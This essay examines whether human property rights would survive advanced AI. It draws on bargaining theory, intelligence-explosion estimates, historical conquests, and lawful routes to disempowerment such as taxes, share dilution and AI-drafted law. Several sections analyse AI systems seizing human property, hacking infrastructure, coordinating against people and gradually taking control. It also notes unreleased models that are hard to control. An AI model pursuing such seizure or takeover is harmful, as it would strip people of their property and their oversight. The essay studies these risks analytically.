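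Maynard Smith and Parker call a rule "paradoxical" if it makes the stronger side give way to the weaker. Such a rule can be stable, but if the stronger side would win 95 per cent of fights, the harm from losing would have to be more than 19 times the value of the prize. They think paradoxical rules are unlikely to evolve in nature. In a related model, where one side has more to gain, a population that starts out ignoring the difference never evolves a paradoxical rule. AI systems, however, would start as the weaker side under a rule that already favoured owners. They could keep following it as they grew stronger, until they passed the threshold at which it stopped being stable.

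Evidence from animals gives limited support to the idea that possession alone settles disputes. The review *Game theory in biology* describes an experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight. Researchers netted the owner of a patch and released him once another male had moved in, and the newcomer won every time. In later field observations, a returning owner usually won his patch back. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) models contestants of equal strength and finds that respect for possession is stable when their holdings are fairly similar, but not when one side has far more. If that result applied to people and AI systems, respect for people's property would not be stable when people owned most of the world's wealth and AI systems owned little.

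### Why a fast shift breaks bargains

People and AI systems could also bargain. Fighting usually destroys something, so there should be a division of the property that both sides prefer to a fight. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises when a party that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep a deal.

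Suppose some property yields 100 a year, and a fight over it would permanently cut that to 80. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning today, so they can expect 64 a year from fighting now. Next year their chance will fall to 30 per cent and stay there. AI systems could then expect 56 a year from a fight and wouldn't accept less, so people could keep at most 44.

Both sides would rather have a deal that gave people 70 a year permanently than fight. But people have no reason to believe the AI systems would keep the deal, because from next year the systems could get more by breaking it. The most the AI systems can credibly offer is the whole 100 this year and 44 a year after that. If each year's income counts for 5 per cent less than the previous year's, this offer is worth 936 to people today, while fighting now is worth 1,280, so they fight.

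Suppose people's chance of winning falls by the same 50 points, but by only one point a year. They can keep 84 in the first year and 0.8 less each year after that, until they reach 44. This income is worth about 1,400, so they don't fight, and waiting remains the better choice in every later year. The AI systems don't fight either, because they already receive what a fight would bring them and will receive more later. The bargain holds during the slow shift, although people still lose nearly half of their income.

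Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. A bargain fails if what the rising side could get by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. Suppose the parties are very patient, the balance shifts only once, and a fight destroys a fraction *d* of what they are fighting over. The bargain then fails if the rising side's chance of winning increases by Δ, where

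Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a fight destroys 20 per cent, it takes a shift of more than 25 percentage points to break the bargain, but a shift of just over two points is enough if the fight destroys only 2 per cent. AI systems that could seize power stations and factories by hacking them, without damaging anything, would be in the second situation, so even modest progress would be dangerous.

The declining side has the stronger reason to act first, because its chances will never be better. If people are the declining side, they could shut down or disarm capable AI systems while they still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes the same argument about states, which might attack a rival that is about to build superintelligence.

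An AI system can also be the declining side. The best model in a given year may expect its successors to be much stronger, and Assadi sees this as a reason for it to protect idle owners. But if it doubts that its successors will respect its property even if it protects those owners now, it has a reason to seize what it can while it is still strong. Rapid progress could therefore make AI systems more careful or more aggressive, depending on whether they think a precedent would restrain their successors.

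According to Powell, two other kinds of commitment problem work in much the same way. One arises when attacking first is an advantage, because a party that keeps talking gives the other side the chance to strike. If a fight destroys 20 per cent of what is at stake, peace breaks down once striking first adds more than 12.5 points to a party's chance of winning and being struck first subtracts as much. The other arises when the parties are bargaining over a source of power. Fearon showed that the weaker side may then avoid war by giving way a little at a time. The danger comes when a single concession shifts the balance of power abruptly, as giving up control of the only factory making the most advanced chips might.

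### Could the shift be sudden?

Assadi's argument depends on the speed of AI progress. The slower it is, the easier it will be to bring AI systems into the existing property system and make them reliant on it. He worries about a software intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI improves its own software. In January 2026, he estimated its chance at 5 to 10 per cent.

The number *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and more efficient software lets proportionally more of them run on the same computers. If one doubling of cumulative effort takes a year, the next takes 2^(1 − *r*) years.

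| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Assadi thought it about 50 per cent likely that *r* had recently been above 1 in AI. He called the available estimates extremely noisy, and the one he trusted most, from computer chess, was the lowest. He reduced his figure sharply because past progress had relied on growing supplies of chips and data. In an explosion, AI systems would have to make do with existing chips and produce their own data, and they could produce the data needed for chess but not for geography.

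Evidence published since then makes an explosion look more likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of AI systems taking over all the research. They also report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. But they judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion.

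*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that *r* combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much research they do with a given amount of computing. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. With efficiency gains alone, progress is limited by the tasks that only people can do, and with capability gains alone, the same computers are spread over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The uncertainty ranges for both extend well below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations.

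That 49 per cent is not directly comparable with Assadi's 5 to 10 per cent, because Tadepalli's model counts only the computers that run AI researchers and leaves out those needed for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of computing is one of the main reasons Assadi reduced his own 50 per cent. The two are therefore fairly close on whether AI systems could do the research fast enough. Tadepalli does not estimate how much a shortage of computers for experiments would slow the systems down.

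That shortage could decide the matter. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), much depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can't, adding more AI researchers soon brings almost no benefit, and software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only under conditions where human researchers could have caused one too. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Assadi's range looks low by December 2026, because the estimates of *r* have held up and AI systems have taken over research work quickly, but nobody has the data to say how low it is.

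Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI has helped its own progress. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company's progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI helped a lot but further progress also became harder, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

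Even without an intelligence explosion, ordinary fast progress might shift power enough to break the bargain. In the example where people start with an 80 per cent chance of winning, a fall of 30 percentage points within a year is enough. AI systems might also gain power by learning to work together. Ten systems that each had a 30 per cent chance of taking some property might have a 95 per cent chance as a group, although none of them had become stronger individually.

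On AXRP, Filan compared such a leap in coordination to human language, which animals never matched, and thought it would be a strange coincidence if people already had every big advance of this kind. Assadi replied that some AI systems would probably miss each new leap but still be useful, so they would have reason to fear the systems that made it.

### How evenly is power spread?

Weak owners depend on other strong parties, so the number of strong parties matters. In late 2026, no company has a clear lead in publicly available AI models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch tried both models on its own work, neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

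Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports another index, which ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. The leader also varies by subject, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead in robotics (79 points to 75) and Claude Fable 5.2 ahead in difficult physics problems. Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in cybersecurity the best of them match the leading private models of six or seven months earlier.

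This is moderately good news for human owners, because an AI system that robbed them would have rivals of similar ability. But companies also have models they haven't released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. Since both companies have such models, the report isn't evidence that either is dominant, but outsiders can't tell how far apart the two are.

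A small lead could also grow very quickly. If one company's research sped up tenfold six months before its rivals' did, it would make five years of progress at today's pace in those six months. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that rivals who expected one actor to gain that ability might attack first.

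Near-ties between companies also protect people only if the AI systems behave as rivals. If all the copies of a model act as one party, three leading models amount to only three parties. The test scores measure what the models can do, and provide very little evidence about whether one company's model would oppose another company's model if the other took human property.

### What conquerors took

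Some people who worry about AI point out that technologically advanced societies have often killed people in weaker ones and taken their property. On AXRP, Filan credits this argument to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything. He expects the worst outcomes when the gap in power is enormous and the two sides don't already share a property system. Four well-known conquests are a rough test of his view.

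| Conquest | Gap in power | Shared legal order beforehand | What the conquered lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British in India, from 1757 | Small at first, later large | Partly, through Mughal institutions | Political control and much of the land's income, though most landowners kept their titles |
| Spanish in Mexico, 1519 to 1521 | Small without local allies, large with them | None | Treasure, tribute and labour at once, and much of the land over the next century |
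| United States and the Cherokees, 1830s | Very large | Partly, through treaties and federal courts | Nearly all their land in the south-east |
| British in Tasmania, 1803 to the 1830s | Very large by the end | None in practice | All their land, without payment |

Assadi is right that the British did not confiscate all property in India. The East India Company won control of Bengal in 1757 partly by making a deal with one of the opposing commanders, and from 1765 it collected the region's taxes under a grant from the Mughal emperor. In 1793 it recognised the zamindars as owners of their estates, but demanded about ten-elevenths of the rent they collected. Many zamindars fell behind on these payments and lost their land at auction.

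After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the governor-general confiscated nearly all the land in the province of Awadh, then returned most of it to landlords who submitted. The British needed those landlords to keep order and collect revenue. Assadi also mentions the rulers of Hyderabad, who kept their lands and titles until 1948, when independent India took over their state. Even then, the last ruler kept a large private fortune.

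Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with only several hundred Spaniards. He captured the Aztec capital two years later because tens of thousands of local people, especially from the rival state of Tlaxcala, fought on his side, and because smallpox had killed many of the defenders. Assadi says that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, which is true of some of them. The Spaniards granted the tribute of a town to Isabel, the emperor Moctezuma's daughter, and Moctezuma's descendants still hold a Spanish dukedom. But the Spaniards tortured the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, to learn where his gold was, and hanged him in 1525.

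Tlaxcala kept its own government and much of its land as a reward for its help. Elsewhere, Spaniards took a great deal of land over the next century, as epidemics killed most of the native population. Assadi argues that the Spaniards kept local nobles because this made the country easier to run. He adds that the Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. In all these cases, the conquerors had a use for the people they left in place.

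The Cherokees are the hardest case for Assadi, because they had dealt with the United States for decades, signed a series of treaties with it, and adopted many of its institutions, including a written constitution, a newspaper and commercial farms. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty that gave up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in the west, though most of the nation opposed it. In 1838 the army forced out about 16,000 people, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

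Assadi draws too sharp a contrast between Thomas Jefferson and Andrew Jackson. He says Jefferson's government encouraged Cherokees to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest, and he blames Jackson for abandoning this policy when it had been working. But Jefferson's administration promised Georgia in 1802 that it would end Indian land titles in the state, and a year later Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then sell land.

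Assadi also argues that removal was irrational, because tribes further west learned that they could not trust the United States. Some evidence supports him. The Seminoles of Florida fought their own removal for seven years, in a war that cost the federal government tens of millions of dollars. But the Georgians who won land in the lottery did not have to pay for that war. A seizure can leave a society worse off and still benefit the people who carry it out, and the same could be true of AI systems.

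In 1823 the Supreme Court held that American courts would not recognise titles that private buyers obtained directly from Indian nations. A Georgia farmer's deed therefore didn't depend on respect for Cherokee ownership, and he could support removal without weakening his own claim. A few hundred Cherokees in North Carolina, who lived outside the Cherokee Nation's borders and under state law, were able to stay. This history helps Assadi's case for having people and AI systems hold property under the same rules and in the same registers, because human titles might then be harder to separate from the rest.

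Tasmania comes closest to total expropriation. The British claimed the whole island without a treaty and turned its hunting grounds into sheep farms. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived there in 1803. By the mid-1830s, violence and disease had left a few hundred at most. The colonial government had moved about 200 to Flinders Island, where many died. British law formally covered Aboriginal Tasmanians, but they could not give evidence in court.

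Assadi stresses the size of the technological gap and says the British had nobody to negotiate with. The second claim is doubtful. From 1830 the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled among the surviving groups and persuaded leaders such as Mannalargenna to stop fighting, though historians disagree about what he promised them in return. Assadi also misleadingly compares the Tasmanians to people of half a million years ago. They were modern humans who managed the land with fire and fought the colonists effectively for several years, and their descendants still live in Tasmania.

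These four cases fit the possession model reasonably well, because the losses were most complete where the owners were weakest. They give less support to the idea that a shared legal order protects the weak, since the Cherokees had treaties and a Supreme Court ruling and still lost their land. The conquerors' aims seem to have mattered more. In India and Mexico they wanted taxes and labour, so they needed the inhabitants and often the local lords. In Georgia and Tasmania, settlers wanted land and had little use for the people on it. Human rentiers in 2100 would own land and shares but have no labour to offer, which puts them closer to the owners in Georgia and Tasmania.

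None of these conquerors, though, held property that depended on the titles they destroyed. Assadi's argument is about AI systems whose property would depend on the titles they might destroy, so these cases can't refute it. They do weaken his more general claim that total expropriation is usually irrational.

Filan also took the Cherokee case as a warning that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagined that each AI system had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property. With 200 such systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. The federal government had promised by treaty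 to protect that land and had an army capable of doing so, but it used the army to remove the Cherokees.

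## How law could survive while people lose what it gave them

Georgia defied the Supreme Court to take the Cherokees' land, but AI systems that wanted people's property might not have to defy anyone, because inherited human law already provides ways to leave an owner with very little. Legislatures can amend statutes and raise taxes, directors can issue new shares, and judges can reinterpret existing laws. AI systems could therefore keep human law while human ownership shrank to a formality. AI owners' fear of setting a precedent would also protect people less than it does against outright expropriation, because nobody would be breaking a rule.

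### Amendments and taxes

A legislature can end a benefit that rests on a statute by changing the statute. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant to the United States, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and he lost his pension under a law Congress had passed only two years earlier. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), on the ground that his payments had given him no accrued property right.

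Land and shares have stronger protection, but constitutions can change too. India amended its constitution to protect laws that took estates from landowners called zamindars. If AI systems got the vote, they could outnumber eight billion people by running more copies of themselves. They might not need the vote, because a legislature that relied on AI-owned companies for most of its revenue would listen to them anyway.

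Taxes could take away much of what the law gave people without any amendment. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after full automation, explains why governments find capital hard to tax. An investor can shift it by putting new profits into a country with lower taxes. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the lower-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take a year at most. Trammell and Patel see good reasons to tax natural resources more heavily than machines, because land can't leave and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. A government competing for AI-owned factories would have the same reasons to tax land, which many people would still own. Real estate already makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

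A woman who earns 60,000 a year might own a house on land that a data centre would rent for 200,000 a year. If the state taxed land at its full rental value, she would owe 200,000 a year and have to leave. She couldn't sell the plot for much, because any buyer would owe the same tax. The courts would still uphold her deed against a trespasser. The tax would also apply to AI-owned land, so AI systems would have little reason to see it as an attack on ownership. Those that mostly owned chips and factories would gain if it replaced taxes on these. No country taxes land this heavily. The revenue could pay every citizen a generous income, if the people or AI systems who wrote the budget wanted that.

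### Shares and signatures

Shareholders can lose money and control without selling any shares. If humans own all 100 shares of a company worth 1,000, each share is worth 10. If the directors then sell 100 new shares to AI investors at 5 each, the company gains 500 in cash and is worth 1,500, but each of its 200 shares is worth only 7.50. The original shareholders have lost a quarter of the value of their shares and half of the votes. They could sue, but American courts rarely second-guess directors who were well informed and had no personal stake in the decision. If the new shares had sold at the fair price of 10, the original shares would have kept their value, but their owners would still have lost half of the votes.

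People can also sign their property away, as *On Owning Galaxies* warned, and it needn't happen in one dramatic deal. An AI system might offer a landowner who collects 30,000 a year in rent a fixed 60,000 a year for life in exchange for her land. But if rents grow by 15 per cent a year, the land will bring in more than 60,000 a year after five years and about 491,000 after 20. English and American courts generally hold adults to contracts they signed without reading, unless there was something like fraud, undue influence or gross unfairness. An offer of twice the current rent doesn't look like any of these. The landowner would need an adviser who worked for her and could forecast rents as well as the buyer could.

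### AI systems as makers of law

In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt describes three roles that AI systems could play. AI systems are subjects of law in practice when their actions comply with it or break it, even if no court can hold them liable. They become consumers of law when they use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and producers and enforcers of law when they write, interpret and administer it.

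The role of producer and enforcer matters most for human owners, because an AI system that drafts statutes or decides cases can change what their titles are worth. A system that only obeys or uses the law has to accept existing titles. Still, using the law can give AI systems both the skill and the motive to reshape it. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make the maximum profit legally. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some that humans couldn't understand. Kolt also compares AI systems to corporations, which gained legal recognition and then influenced the law for their own, sometimes antisocial, ends.

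AI systems already write some law. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023 and that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. AI models can also help write rules for themselves. Anthropic credits several Claude models as co-authors of Claude's constitution and says they often supplied first drafts. Kolt worries that an AI system with influence over legislation might, for example, loosen cryptocurrency rules to make its own transactions easier.

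A few models might also do most of this work, a situation Kolt calls a "legal monoculture". The same model could draft a statute, advise the legislators who vote on it and help the judge who applies it. If that model slightly favoured productive use of land over idle ownership, courts everywhere could develop the same bias at once, and an appeal court using the same model might not notice.

People can lose what a law gave them even if its words stay the same. The American constitution has let governments take private property for "public use", with just compensation, since 1791. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this allowed a city to clear people's homes for private development that would help the local economy. An AI judge could follow that reasoning wherever a data centre would be worth more than a house, which might be almost anywhere.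 The owner would get today's market price and lose all the later growth. *Kelo* made voters furious, and legislators who had to answer to them restricted such takings in more than 40 states.

Stricter enforcement could also change how much people pay under an old law. Say a landlord breaks 50 minor housing rules a year, each with a fine of 1,000, and inspectors catch one breach in a hundred. She pays 500 a year on average. If AI inspectors catch every breach, she pays 50,000 under the same statute. Kolt calls this "perfect enforcement" and warns that people could be punished before they could challenge a bad law in court. He also thinks AI systems might set standards of care that no human could meet. If a judge took "reasonable care" to mean noticing what a careful AI would have noticed, a human landlord could be held liable for almost any accident.

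Courts disagree about how much of this work judges may hand over. In August, Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reported a ruling that judicial immunity covers a judge accused of relying entirely on AI for an order. The losing party can normally appeal such an order but can't sue the judge over it. By December, a judge had included instructions addressed to AI agents in an opinion, according to Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026).

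Quebec's courts adopted much stricter guidelines after a judge's decision cited cases that AI had made up, as the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) describes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. Judges there may use AI to correct or translate what they have already written, but not to reason about the law, weigh evidence, decide a case or draft the reasons. Rules like these would leave the most important of Kolt's roles to humans, as long as human judges could still keep up with disputes between AI systems.

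### Why owning capital may not keep control

Europe's aristocracy is a discouraging precedent for the expectation that human owners will stay in charge, which in effect treats humanity as an aristocracy with a very productive workforce. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics, so they were well placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years, they had lost their dominance nearly everywhere, and in Britain this happened mostly by lawful means.

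One reason is that the new capital was of a different kind. A landowner knew what a field would yield but not what a cotton mill would, so he couldn't judge which mills to buy or how much rent a mill owner could afford. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they didn't need much of his money. He could have tried to buy a little of everything, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't identify in time. Similarly, people might own the land, houses and companies of 2030, but most later growth could come from kinds of capital nobody has invented yet.

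Even owners who invest in the right companies may have little control over them. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and the gap would be much wider if AI systems ran the company and people could not understand their decisions.

Britain's landowners dominated the House of Lords, which could block any bill until 1911. Parliament introduced a new tax on inherited estates in 1894, while the Lords still had this veto, and the top rate rose from 8 per cent to 80 per cent by 1949. The dukes kept their titles throughout. Although the landowners lost their political dominance, many of their descendants are still rich, and the Grosvenor family still owns a good deal of central London. The landowners also lost power to other people, who lived under the same laws and had roughly the same needs.

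The arithmetic doesn't depend on the history. Suppose people and AI systems each own half of all capital, worth 50, and the human half grows by 5 per cent a year while the AI half grows by 15 per cent.

| Years | Human-owned capital | AI-owned capital | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 81 | 202 | 29% |
| 20 | 133 | 818 | 14% |
| 30 | 216 | 3,311 | 6% |

AI systems don't have to be better investors to get this result. The figures are the same if everyone earns 15 per cent, but people spend 10 points of that on living while AI systems reinvest everything. A person who lives entirely on investments has to spend some of the return, so the wealth of an AI system that spends less will slowly outgrow hers, even if both follow every rule.

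### Why governments look after people

A smaller share of wealth would matter less to people if governments kept protecting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have protected people partly because they needed workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund the state and soldiers to defend it. Voting is the visible way people keep a government on their side, but the government's need for their cooperation may have mattered more. The paper says the importance of this need can be hard to recognise because people have never seen what happens without it.

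Closing a school, for example, might save a government 10 a year but cost it 15 a year in tax that better-educated workers would have paid. Even a government that cared nothing for children would keep the school open. If nobody earned wages, closing it would still save 10 but cost the treasury nothing, and voters would be the only obstacle.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if no AI system plots against them. Companies hand decisions to AI because rivals that do so grow faster, and governments do the same to keep up with other countries. In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous,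 and the law becomes so complex that they can't use it without AI help.

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already get more of their revenue from oil than from taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them as a warning and recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. The Saudi and Omani governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political say. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose political power than that they would fall into poverty. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, though most Norwegians also work and pay taxes.

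Trammell and Patel argue that political power may come from the ability to cause damage rather than from economic usefulness, and that this ability could stay widespread after human labour lost its value. They hope people could keep enough of it to demand a say in the law, but not enough to cause a global catastrophe. That balance would be hard to achieve, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run police and armies to predict unrest and stop it early. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which human labour loses its value assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while some jobs still needed people, governments would still need workers.

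### Retirees, funds and a smaller share of a larger total

The most familiar reply is that retirees live well without working and nobody takes their savings. This correctly shows that a person can live on property alone under existing law, but it is much weaker as a claim about political power. Retirees vote, they have children who work, and most workers expect to retire. The reply therefore depends on the people who make the law being retired, loving someone who is, or expecting to retire. AI systems would share only the last motive, and only if they expected to become obsolete, as Assadi's A systems do.

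Even with these advantages, retirees can lose money lawfully. In 2013 a federal judge held that Detroit could cut its pensions in bankruptcy, although Michigan's constitution protected them. Retired city workers other than police and firefighters lost 4.5 per cent of their pensions and all future increases for inflation. They would have lost far more if charities and the state government hadn't contributed hundreds of millions of dollars.

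Another reply is that people can share in whatever grows by buying funds that hold a little of every company. The researcher Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that AI systems could invest on people's behalf. He doubts that AI systems would save much themselves, because cheap copying could push their wages down to the cost of running them. If they did earn more, people could tax that income at over 50 per cent. A commenter replied that some AI systems would earn more than they cost to run and reinvest the difference, as companies do. Davidson's view is also hard to reconcile with Assadi's, since AI systems that save nothing have no property of their own to protect.

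Broad funds don't yet include everything. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in 2025, and 42 per cent of Americans held no stock in 2022. In a 2025 reply to Davidson, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. New firms also tend to grow fastest while private, as Trammell and Patel note, so people who can buy shares only after a stock-market listing miss much of the gain.

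This reply assumes that lawmakers will let people buy the assets that matter and go on enforcing shareholders' rights. Jan Kulveit similarly objected to Davidson that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people who live on either need the state more than before. Davidson asked why, since income depends on the state today as well. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more money, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

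Kulveit also pointed to Britain's customs service, which has collected money in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, although the monarch no longer decides how it is spent. Another commenter objected that the monarchy's decline was hardly quiet or lawful, since English kings lost their powers through rebellion and one was executed.

Davidson suggests that a state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a fund, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. People would then not need a new payment every year, but they would still depend on later legislators to leave the funds alone. He thinks power is more likely to end up mostly with a few people than to be lost by everyone, because the heads of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and act on the answer. In that case, ordinary shareholders would still live under laws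 that a small group could change. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies that AI systems would run for human owners, likewise accepts that some safeguards against disempowerment will have to be political.

People could also be very well off with a small share. In the table, their share falls from 50 to 14 per cent over 20 years, but they end up owning more than two and a half times as much as at the start. If medicine, entertainment and travel become cheaper too, most people might live better than today's rich.

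Land and energy are different, because AI systems would want them too. If land prices rise in line with total wealth, they go up about nine and a half times in those 20 years, and people's capital then buys only 28 per cent as much land as it did at the start. People who already own a home are protected from rising rents but not from a tax on the land's value. A small share of the economy is therefore ample only if the legislature keeps necessities and taxes on homes affordable for people who own little and no longer pay for much of the state.
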